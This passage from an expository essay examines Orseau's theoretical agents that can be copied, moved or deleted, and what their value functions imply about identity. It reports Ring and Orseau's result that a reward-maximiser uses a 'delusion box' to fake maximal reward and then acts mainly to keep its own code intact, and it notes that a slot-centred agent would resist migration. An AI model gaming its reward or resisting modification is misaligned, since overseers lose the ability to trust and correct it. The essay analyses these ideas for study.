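Orseau also defined learning versions of his three multi-slot agents. They use the same value functions as the informed agents, averaged over many possible environments. Unlike ordinary AIXI, these learners have a formula for copies. But if they consider every computable multi-slot environment, they cannot tell from experience when the formula applies, because any history that an agent can have in a teleporter also fits an environment that never copies anyone. Even a message announcing "you have been copied" would not be proof, since an agent could receive the same message in a world without copying. Orseau therefore expected all three learners to behave much like AIXI, though he did not prove it.

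He solved the problem by having the learners consider only delayed-delete teleporters with the same known rewards. These environments differ only in how they assign slots, so a learner is certain that copying happens but doesn't know which slot each copy will end up in. In each environment, three computable functions determine the agent's slot after it chooses to stay, the doomed copy's slot after a copying, and the survivor's slot after a copying. The only constraint is that the doomed copy and the survivor get different slots, so in some environments the survivor remains in the old slot.

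The copy-centred learner's valuation doesn't depend on which slots its copies occupy, so the same policy is best in every environment in the set, and therefore also in the weighted average. By Proposition 7, the learner behaves exactly like the informed copy-centred agent, and at γ = 0.9 it requires more than 11R'.

A long run of successful trips doesn't change the agent's beliefs, because every environment in the set guarantees a survivor who remembers R, R, R, so that memory is not evidence for one environment over another. The agent could not have learned from experience that its environment belongs to this set, since environments without copying could explain its history equally well. Its designer has to rule all of those out in advance.

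### Identity by habit

The static slot-centred learner behaves much more strangely. Its informed counterpart never lets the world copy it if staying gives any reward. Proposition 8 concerns the learner for slot 1 when both actions give the same positive reward (R = R' > 0). Suppose someone forces this agent to follow a fixed computable rule, such as always teleporting, never teleporting, or teleporting only at prime-numbered steps. After long enough, the agent will keep following the rule without being forced.

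The value function counts only rewards that arrive in slot 1 for an agent that has never left it. An environment in which the agent has already left slot 1 therefore adds nothing to the value of any action and doesn't affect the choice. Of the remaining environments, some, with total weight w, will keep the agent in slot 1 for as long as it follows the rule. The others, with total weight ε, will eventually move it out even though it follows the rule. As the forced steps go by, more and more of these environments move the agent out and stop counting, so ε becomes arbitrarily small while w stays the same.

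Since both actions pay R, following the rule forever is worth at least wR / (1 − γ). One of the environments that make up w, with weight v, keeps the agent in slot 1 while it follows the rule and moves it to slot 2 as soon as it does anything else. Breaking the rule is worth nothing in that environment, so overall it is worth less than (w − v + ε)R / (1 − γ). Once ε is smaller than v, following the rule is better.

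For example, let w = 0.3, v = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.002. Following the rule is then worth at least 3R, and breaking it is worth less than 2.92R. Orseau's proof covers only equal rewards, but the same arithmetic shows that the habit need not be strong, since it is certain to hold only if the other action gives no more than about 2.7% extra reward.

Orseau writes that the agent "can learn by habituation what its identity is". "Learn" overstates what happens, because when R = R', every environment in the restricted set sends the survivors the same observations, so even a very long history contains no information about slots. In Orseau's delayed-delete environment, an agent that has teleported three times is in slot 4. It goes on choosing as if it had been in slot 1 all along, because its choice affects its value only in that case. No observation ever contradicted the environments that the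 value function stopped counting.

Leike and Hutter make ordinary AIXI just as obedient with a "dogmatic" prior. This prior gives a large initial weight to an environment in which AIXI receives zero reward forever once it departs from a chosen policy, so AIXI follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. Orseau's agent needs no specially chosen weights, because the forced history removes the environments in which following the rule is the dangerous option.

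### The red and blue rooms

In his conference talk, Orseau posed a similar problem about people. You go to sleep in a grey room, and during the night an automatic process duplicates you, then moves the left copy to a blue room and the right copy to a red room. In the morning, the copy in the blue room gets $100,000, and the copy in the red room dies painlessly. Orseau asked his audience whether they would accept the deal.

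Now suppose someone has already forced you to go through this on 1,000 nights, without the money, and you woke up in the blue room every time. Do you accept now? What if you hear that on night 1,001 the left copy will go to the red room and the right copy to the blue one?

A copy-centred agent that knows the procedure would give the same answer all three times, because one copy gets the money and the other dies regardless of the past nights or the swap. Ordinary AIXI, with 1,000 blue mornings in its history, would take the deal on the old terms.

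The swap is harder for anyone who relies on habit. The 1,000 nights fit the rules "I wake up in the blue room" and "I wake up as the left copy" equally well. On night 1,001, the person should expect $100,000 if the first rule holds, but death if the second does. No number of earlier nights could show which rule to trust, because both rules fit all of them.

It isn't clear that the 1,000 nights are evidence of anything. If a sleeper became one of the two copies at random each night, the probability of 1,000 blue mornings in a row would be 2^−1000, which seems to refute the idea, but the procedure guarantees that somebody will have this memory. Each of the 1,000 people who died in the red room had also gone to sleep with an unbroken record of blue mornings. So it matters whether the fact to be explained is that this particular sleeper has the record or only that someone does. Orseau's slides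 raise the questions about the deal but don't answer them.

### An environment that fits every history

Orseau's "universal environment" copies every agent at every step, sending 0 to the copy that stays and 1 to the copy in a new slot. It gives the same kind of guarantee for every possible history because, for any deterministic single-agent world of 0s and 1s, there is always exactly one agent in the universal environment whose history fits that world.

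For a learning agent, the universal environment is a hypothesis that no observation can count against. The hypothesis that observations come from a fair coin is also compatible with every history, but it gives each new observation a probability of only 1/2, so its weight halves at every step relative to a hypothesis that predicted the observation with certainty. The universal environment makes it certain that some agent has the observed history, so its weight never falls like this. Orseau remarks that this raises questions about what anyone can know about their world.

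This environment also gives the agent no reason to prefer any action, because the same two observations follow whatever it does. Suppose the reward equals the observation, 1 or 0. With γ = 0.9, the copy-centred agent averages 1/2 per step, so every action is worth 5. For a slot-centred agent in its own slot, every action is worth 0, because the copy that stays always sees 0. However much weight a learner gives this environment, it adds the same amount to the value of each action, so the learner's choice depends only on its other hypotheses.

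Orseau notes that a variant in which the action determines which copy gets which observation would have some predictive power. If action 1 gives the observation 1 to the copy that stays, a slot-centred agent can earn 1 at every step, which is worth 10. A copy-centred agent still has no preference, because one of its copies sees 1 and the other sees 0 whichever action it takes.

The slides leave open how AIXI would behave in the universal environment. If an AIXI's history happened to look like a series of chess games, it would presumably keep planning chess moves. After each move, one of its two copies would see the game continue, and the other would receive an observation that makes no sense in chess.

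## What the results show about identity and embedded agency

Orseau meant the two teleporters as experiments on identity. The argument from an agent's choices to its identity is short:

1. A rational agent performs an action if it expects to receive a large enough reward for doing so.
2. The slot-centred agents are rational and know how the teleporter works, yet no reward gets them to use it.
3. They therefore don't expect to receive the reward themselves. Whoever collects it is a different agent, so something in the procedure fails to preserve identity.
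4. In general, one can read an agent's identity from the way it plans.

In his second paper in the volume edited by Goertzel and colleagues, Orseau turns this conclusion into a definition: "the agent's identity is defined by how it plans its future—and conversely."

The argument works only for agents that know the procedure. Ordinary AIXI uses the delayed-delete teleporter, but none of its hypotheses contains a second copy. Its choice is therefore not evidence about whether the survivor is the same agent.

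### Did the experiment find anything?

Orseau built the slot-centred agent's refusal to teleport into its value function, so it is not a discovery. The agent ignores rewards outside its slot by definition, so the proof that it stays takes two lines. Orseau comes close to conceding this when, after defining the agents, he leaves open whether they always act as they should and adds that what counts as correct is "the problem itself".

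Some of the results were less predictable. It is hard to guess from equal weights that the reward threshold for a trip rises to 11R' when a copy lasts one step, or that a static learner would keep whatever habit someone forced on it. The experiments are good at showing what a definition commits its holder to, but the agents' behaviour can't settle whether those commitments are acceptable.

An agent can also care about a reward without expecting to receive it. A parent who buys life insurance gives up money so that their child will receive a payout after the parent's death, but this doesn't make parent and child the same person. One of the agents on Orseau's list counts the rewards of every agent that has ever produced the actions 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. If planning defines identity, this agent is identical to all of those agents. It is more natural to say that it cares about other agents' rewards.

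An agent's refusal to give up anything for a later reward also doesn't show that it will be a different agent by then. In a world without copying, an agent with γ = 0 remains the same agent, but it is too short-sighted to give up anything for a reward two steps away.

In Orseau's slides, the copy-centred agent may either care about its copies or expect to become one of them. The formula is the same in both cases, so the agent makes the same choices, and no experiment of this kind can distinguish the two interpretations.

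A good defence of Orseau is that the programmer of a copyable agent has to write some value function, whereas a human traveller may only wonder whether the person on Mars will be them. Orseau's question of which future agents the program should plan to benefit is therefore a practical one. A company that moves its software between machines every night doesn't want a slot-centred agent, which would resist every move. If the company copies first and deletes afterwards, it doesn't want equal weights either. But this defence doesn't support the stronger claim, because a programmer who picks a value function to make migration easy decides how the agent will treat its copies without finding out which of them it is.

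A language model picks up its ideas about itself from training and from its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, rather than from such a formula. *Models differ in identity propensities*, a post from the 2026 research project The Artificial Self, reports how 13 models from six companies rated different identities. The experimenters assigned each model an identity in its system prompt, said they might switch it, and asked the model to rate the alternatives from 1 to 5. Six prompts identified the model with one conversation, its trained weights, all its running instances, its model family, its character, or the model together with its tools and memory. A seventh said only that it was an AI assistant. Models given one of the first six identities made it their top choice 75 to 96% of the time, while models with the seventh prompt preferred to switch in 84%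 of trials. Under that seventh prompt, 11 of the 13 models rated "character" highest, and its average rating was 4.1. The assigned identity explained 15 to 55% of the variation in a model's ratings, and the appeal of the identity on offer explained 22 to 55%. In a related test of 15 models, a self-contradictory identity averaged −1.72 on a scale from −2 to 2, although *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports that models already assigned such an identity can prefer to keep it. Training strongly shapes answers like these. The models also gave up nothing by answering as they did, so the ratings don't measure what any of them would give up to avoid being copied or deleted.

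### What Parfit's view would charge for the trip

Parfit would reject the question behind Orseau's experiment. He thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. This usually goes together with identity, but it can't when a person divides in two, because one person can't be identical to two different people. Parfit argued that the original person's relation to each of the two still contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and that the existence of one doesn't undermine the relation to the other.

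Both of Orseau's copies remember everything the traveller remembered. Someone who shares Parfit's view has no reason to halve the survivor's value just because another program shares its memories for one step, so they shouldn't demand 11 times the reward.

Parfit compared the traveller left behind on Earth to someone who has taken a sleeping pill. Some pills leave a person awake for an hour and then erase the memory of the second half. During that half hour, the person is on a branch that is about to end, because whoever wakes up in the morning won't remember it. This is a little eerie, but few people would want a large payment for it, let alone one that grows with how much they care about the rest of their life. The copy about to be deleted is in much the same position for a single step.

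A fair payment is easy to calculate. Suppose the doomed copy's last step is unpleasant, at a cost of c, and both copies count in full. Always copying is then worth (R − c) / (1 − γ), so the agent copies if

R > R' + c

If that step is as bad as an ordinary step at home is good, then c equals R' and the price is 2R' whatever the discount factor, instead of 11R' or 101R'.

However, Parfit's view doesn't supply a complete value function. Counting every copy in full gives infinite values when copies multiply fast enough, which is why Orseau avoided it. It also means that using a machine that made two permanent copies, each earning R' per step, would have twice the value of staying at home. Parfit's argument doesn't imply that two survivors are twice as good as one. An agent that counted only its best-off copy would avoid both problems and assign no extra value to the delayed deletion, but it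 would ignore any suffering of the copy left behind.

### Selfishness that survives reflection

Copies can also come to want different things. Wei Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, compared three designs for a selfish agent:

- A perception-based agent, such as AIXI, values what it perceives.
- A self-describing agent has a fixed goal about the world, and the goal contains a detailed description of one individual, namely the agent itself.
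- A narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone. With each observation it makes, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Dai finds only the self-describing agent stable under reflection, meaning that it would not choose to rewrite its own values. The other two, the perception-based and narrowing agents, fail the counterfactual mugging test. In this test, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and, on tails, asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that would pay therefore gains $4,950 on average. Once the perception-based and narrowing agents see tails, they no longer count the heads outcome, so they keep their money. Before the toss, they would therefore choose to turn themselves into a different kind of agent.

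The discussion under Dai's post adds a case in which someone is about to copy an egoist. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist hopes that this copy will choose the 2 units, since both copies are its future selves, but once the copy exists, it takes the 1 unit for itself.

Orseau's copy-centred agent would have the same conflict. With equal weights and no discounting, it values a plan to give at 1 and a plan to keep at 1/2. After the copying, the copy that chooses counts only its own descendants, so it keeps. A time-consistent agent must foresee this, but before the copying it still prefers giving, so it would sacrifice up to half a unit of value to bind its copy to give. The conflict doesn't arise in Orseau's papers because a history-based environment doesn't let one copy's action affect another copy's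 reward.

The static slot-centred agent is closest to Dai's self-describing one. If all its copies want to maximise the rewards in slot 1, they agree about who should get what, both before and after the copying. This requires dropping Orseau's condition that the agent has never left the slot. But this stability is only a weak reason to favour the agent, because it refuses every teleporter and describes itself by a slot number that it may be unable to observe.

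Dai doubts that the self-describing design fits people either, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. People may have started out perception-based or narrowing and later frozen their values. They could also decide that the narrowing was a mistake and undo it. Anyone who undid it back to the first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know which of these options people should choose.

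### Moving the agent into the world

Orseau had been making AIXI-like agents part of their environment in stages since 2011. That year, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, which still ran on an infinitely fast outside computer called an oracle. The paper also gave the agent a "delusion box" that can replace its observations with any others. A reward-maximising agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward at every step. It can then lose reward only if its program is changed. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact.

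Orseau's teleporter test would not work on such an agent. If the highest possible reward is 1 and the agent already gives itself 1 at every step, offering it R cannot increase its reward. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that rewards "can easily be faked".

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the oracle as well. In their final model, the agent is a string of bits in the world. The world's laws run it, determine how much computing it gets, and may overwrite it. One of their illustrations is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. The agent starts as a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. The agent and its heart may drift away from the original cells. Orseau and Ring ask, "Who is the agent?"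 They suggest three possible answers, the initial program, the utility function or the discounting of future utility, but don't choose one.

In this model, the utility function determines the answer to the teleporter question. The agent is a locationist if the function checks for the heart only in the original patch, and a contentist if it checks anywhere on the grid. The programmer chooses the function before the first step, and the agent need not contain it.

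In the 2013 interview, Orseau asked how anyone could identify an AI as a single entity if it can duplicate itself and split across many machines. He told people who found the 2012 model too difficult to use that it was meant to be realistic, not to yield easy theorems. A year later, the multi-slot framework was made somewhat less realistic so that theorems about copying could be proved.

| Model | What runs the agent | What the world can do to it |
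|---|---|---|
| AIXI | an oracle | send observations and rewards |
| Ring and Orseau, 2011 | an oracle | read and rewrite its program |
| Orseau and Ring, 2012 (final model) | the world | read, rewrite and destroy it, and limit its computing |
| Multi-slot framework, 2014 | an oracle | move, copy and delete it, but not read or edit it |

Keeping the slots unreadable prevents a world from singling out an agent by its program. Orseau and Ring point out that when the world can read an agent's program, for every agent there is a world that gives that agent no reward and every other agent the maximum. No agent can then do as well as all the others in every world.

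In 2019, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant brought such problems together in a research programme on embedded agency, which asks how an agent can make choices, model a world larger than itself, trust its successors and keep its parts from working against it. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) thinks a rigorous answer would amount to a theory of how to design superintelligence, because it would have to explain how to reason well with limited computing power. Orseau's agents have unlimited computing power. They are relevant mainly to the question about successors, and only when those successors can't affect one another.

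### The grain of truth

In his slides, Orseau calls the obstacle that kept the copies apart the "grain of truth" problem. A Bayesian learner is guaranteed to learn the truth only if it gives the true hypothesis a weight above zero. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Adding such worlds doesn't solve the problem by itself, because an agent that plans over the larger set is even harder to compute, and a world that contains this new agent is again missing from the set.

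The solution uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. This could lead to a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1 and then do the opposite. To avoid this, the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. The program then outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. A version of AIXI with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can contain other agents like it.

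Wyeth and Hutter credit Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) with a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate its answers with guesses that eventually settle, although nobody can tell in general when they have. They also cite a 2025 paper by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor that uses reflective oracles to provide the grain of truth for Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment. The problem that Orseau avoided in 2014 therefore now has a solution, at least for agents with unlimited computing power.

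Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that AIXI fails if it is simply made to predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this variant joint AIXI. They examined it in a trivial world where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same digit back as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct digit falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, so it never becomes reliably confident of the rule.

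This result does not prove that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. The action sequences that make joint AIXI fail are incomputable and chosen by an adversary, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. The failure also depends on joint AIXI's predictions summing to less than 1, a shortfall that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the probability of death. If joint AIXI rescales its predictions to sum to 1, it learns any computable deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes.

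An agent can benefit from predicting its own actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back in, because it plans its future actions and never predicts that they will go wrong. An agent that predicts them can learn to stay out, but it can also distrust itself for no reason. In another of Wyeth's examples, an excellent swimmer wants to reach the next island but stays ashore because it is unsure whether it will swim once in the water. Wyeth offered a proof that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked it as broken.

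### Reasoning about a twin

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes self-predicting agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Like AIXI, they give simpler hypotheses more weight, but each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. A universe with two similar agents can be described by a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, so from the start these agents give some weight to the possibility that other agents are similar to them.

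Suppose both copies in the example from Dai's post get the choice that only one of them had. Each gets 1 if both keep and 2 if both give. If only one gives, the keeper gets 3 and the giver gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Keeping is better by 1 whatever the other does, so classical game theory recommends it. But if an agent thinks its twin will make the same choice with probability q, its expected payoff is 2q from giving and q + 3(1 − q) from keeping, so it gives if q is more than 3/4. For exact copies in the same situation, q should be close to 1, so both give, as the egoist had hoped before the copying.

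Each twin gives because its own giving is evidence that it will receive, not because it values the other's reward. If only one of them has a choice, as in the original example, its giving is no longer evidence of this, so it keeps its 1 unit. Predicting copies better can therefore resolve some conflicts between them, but it doesn't determine whether an agent should count a copy's reward as its own.

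In the delayed-delete teleporter, the doomed copy and the survivor can do nothing for each other, so their similarity gives neither of them a reason to act differently. Even if the traveller could predict both copies' futures perfectly before the copying, it would still need a weight for each. Reflective oracles and self-prediction don't provide these weights, so the designer has to choose them.
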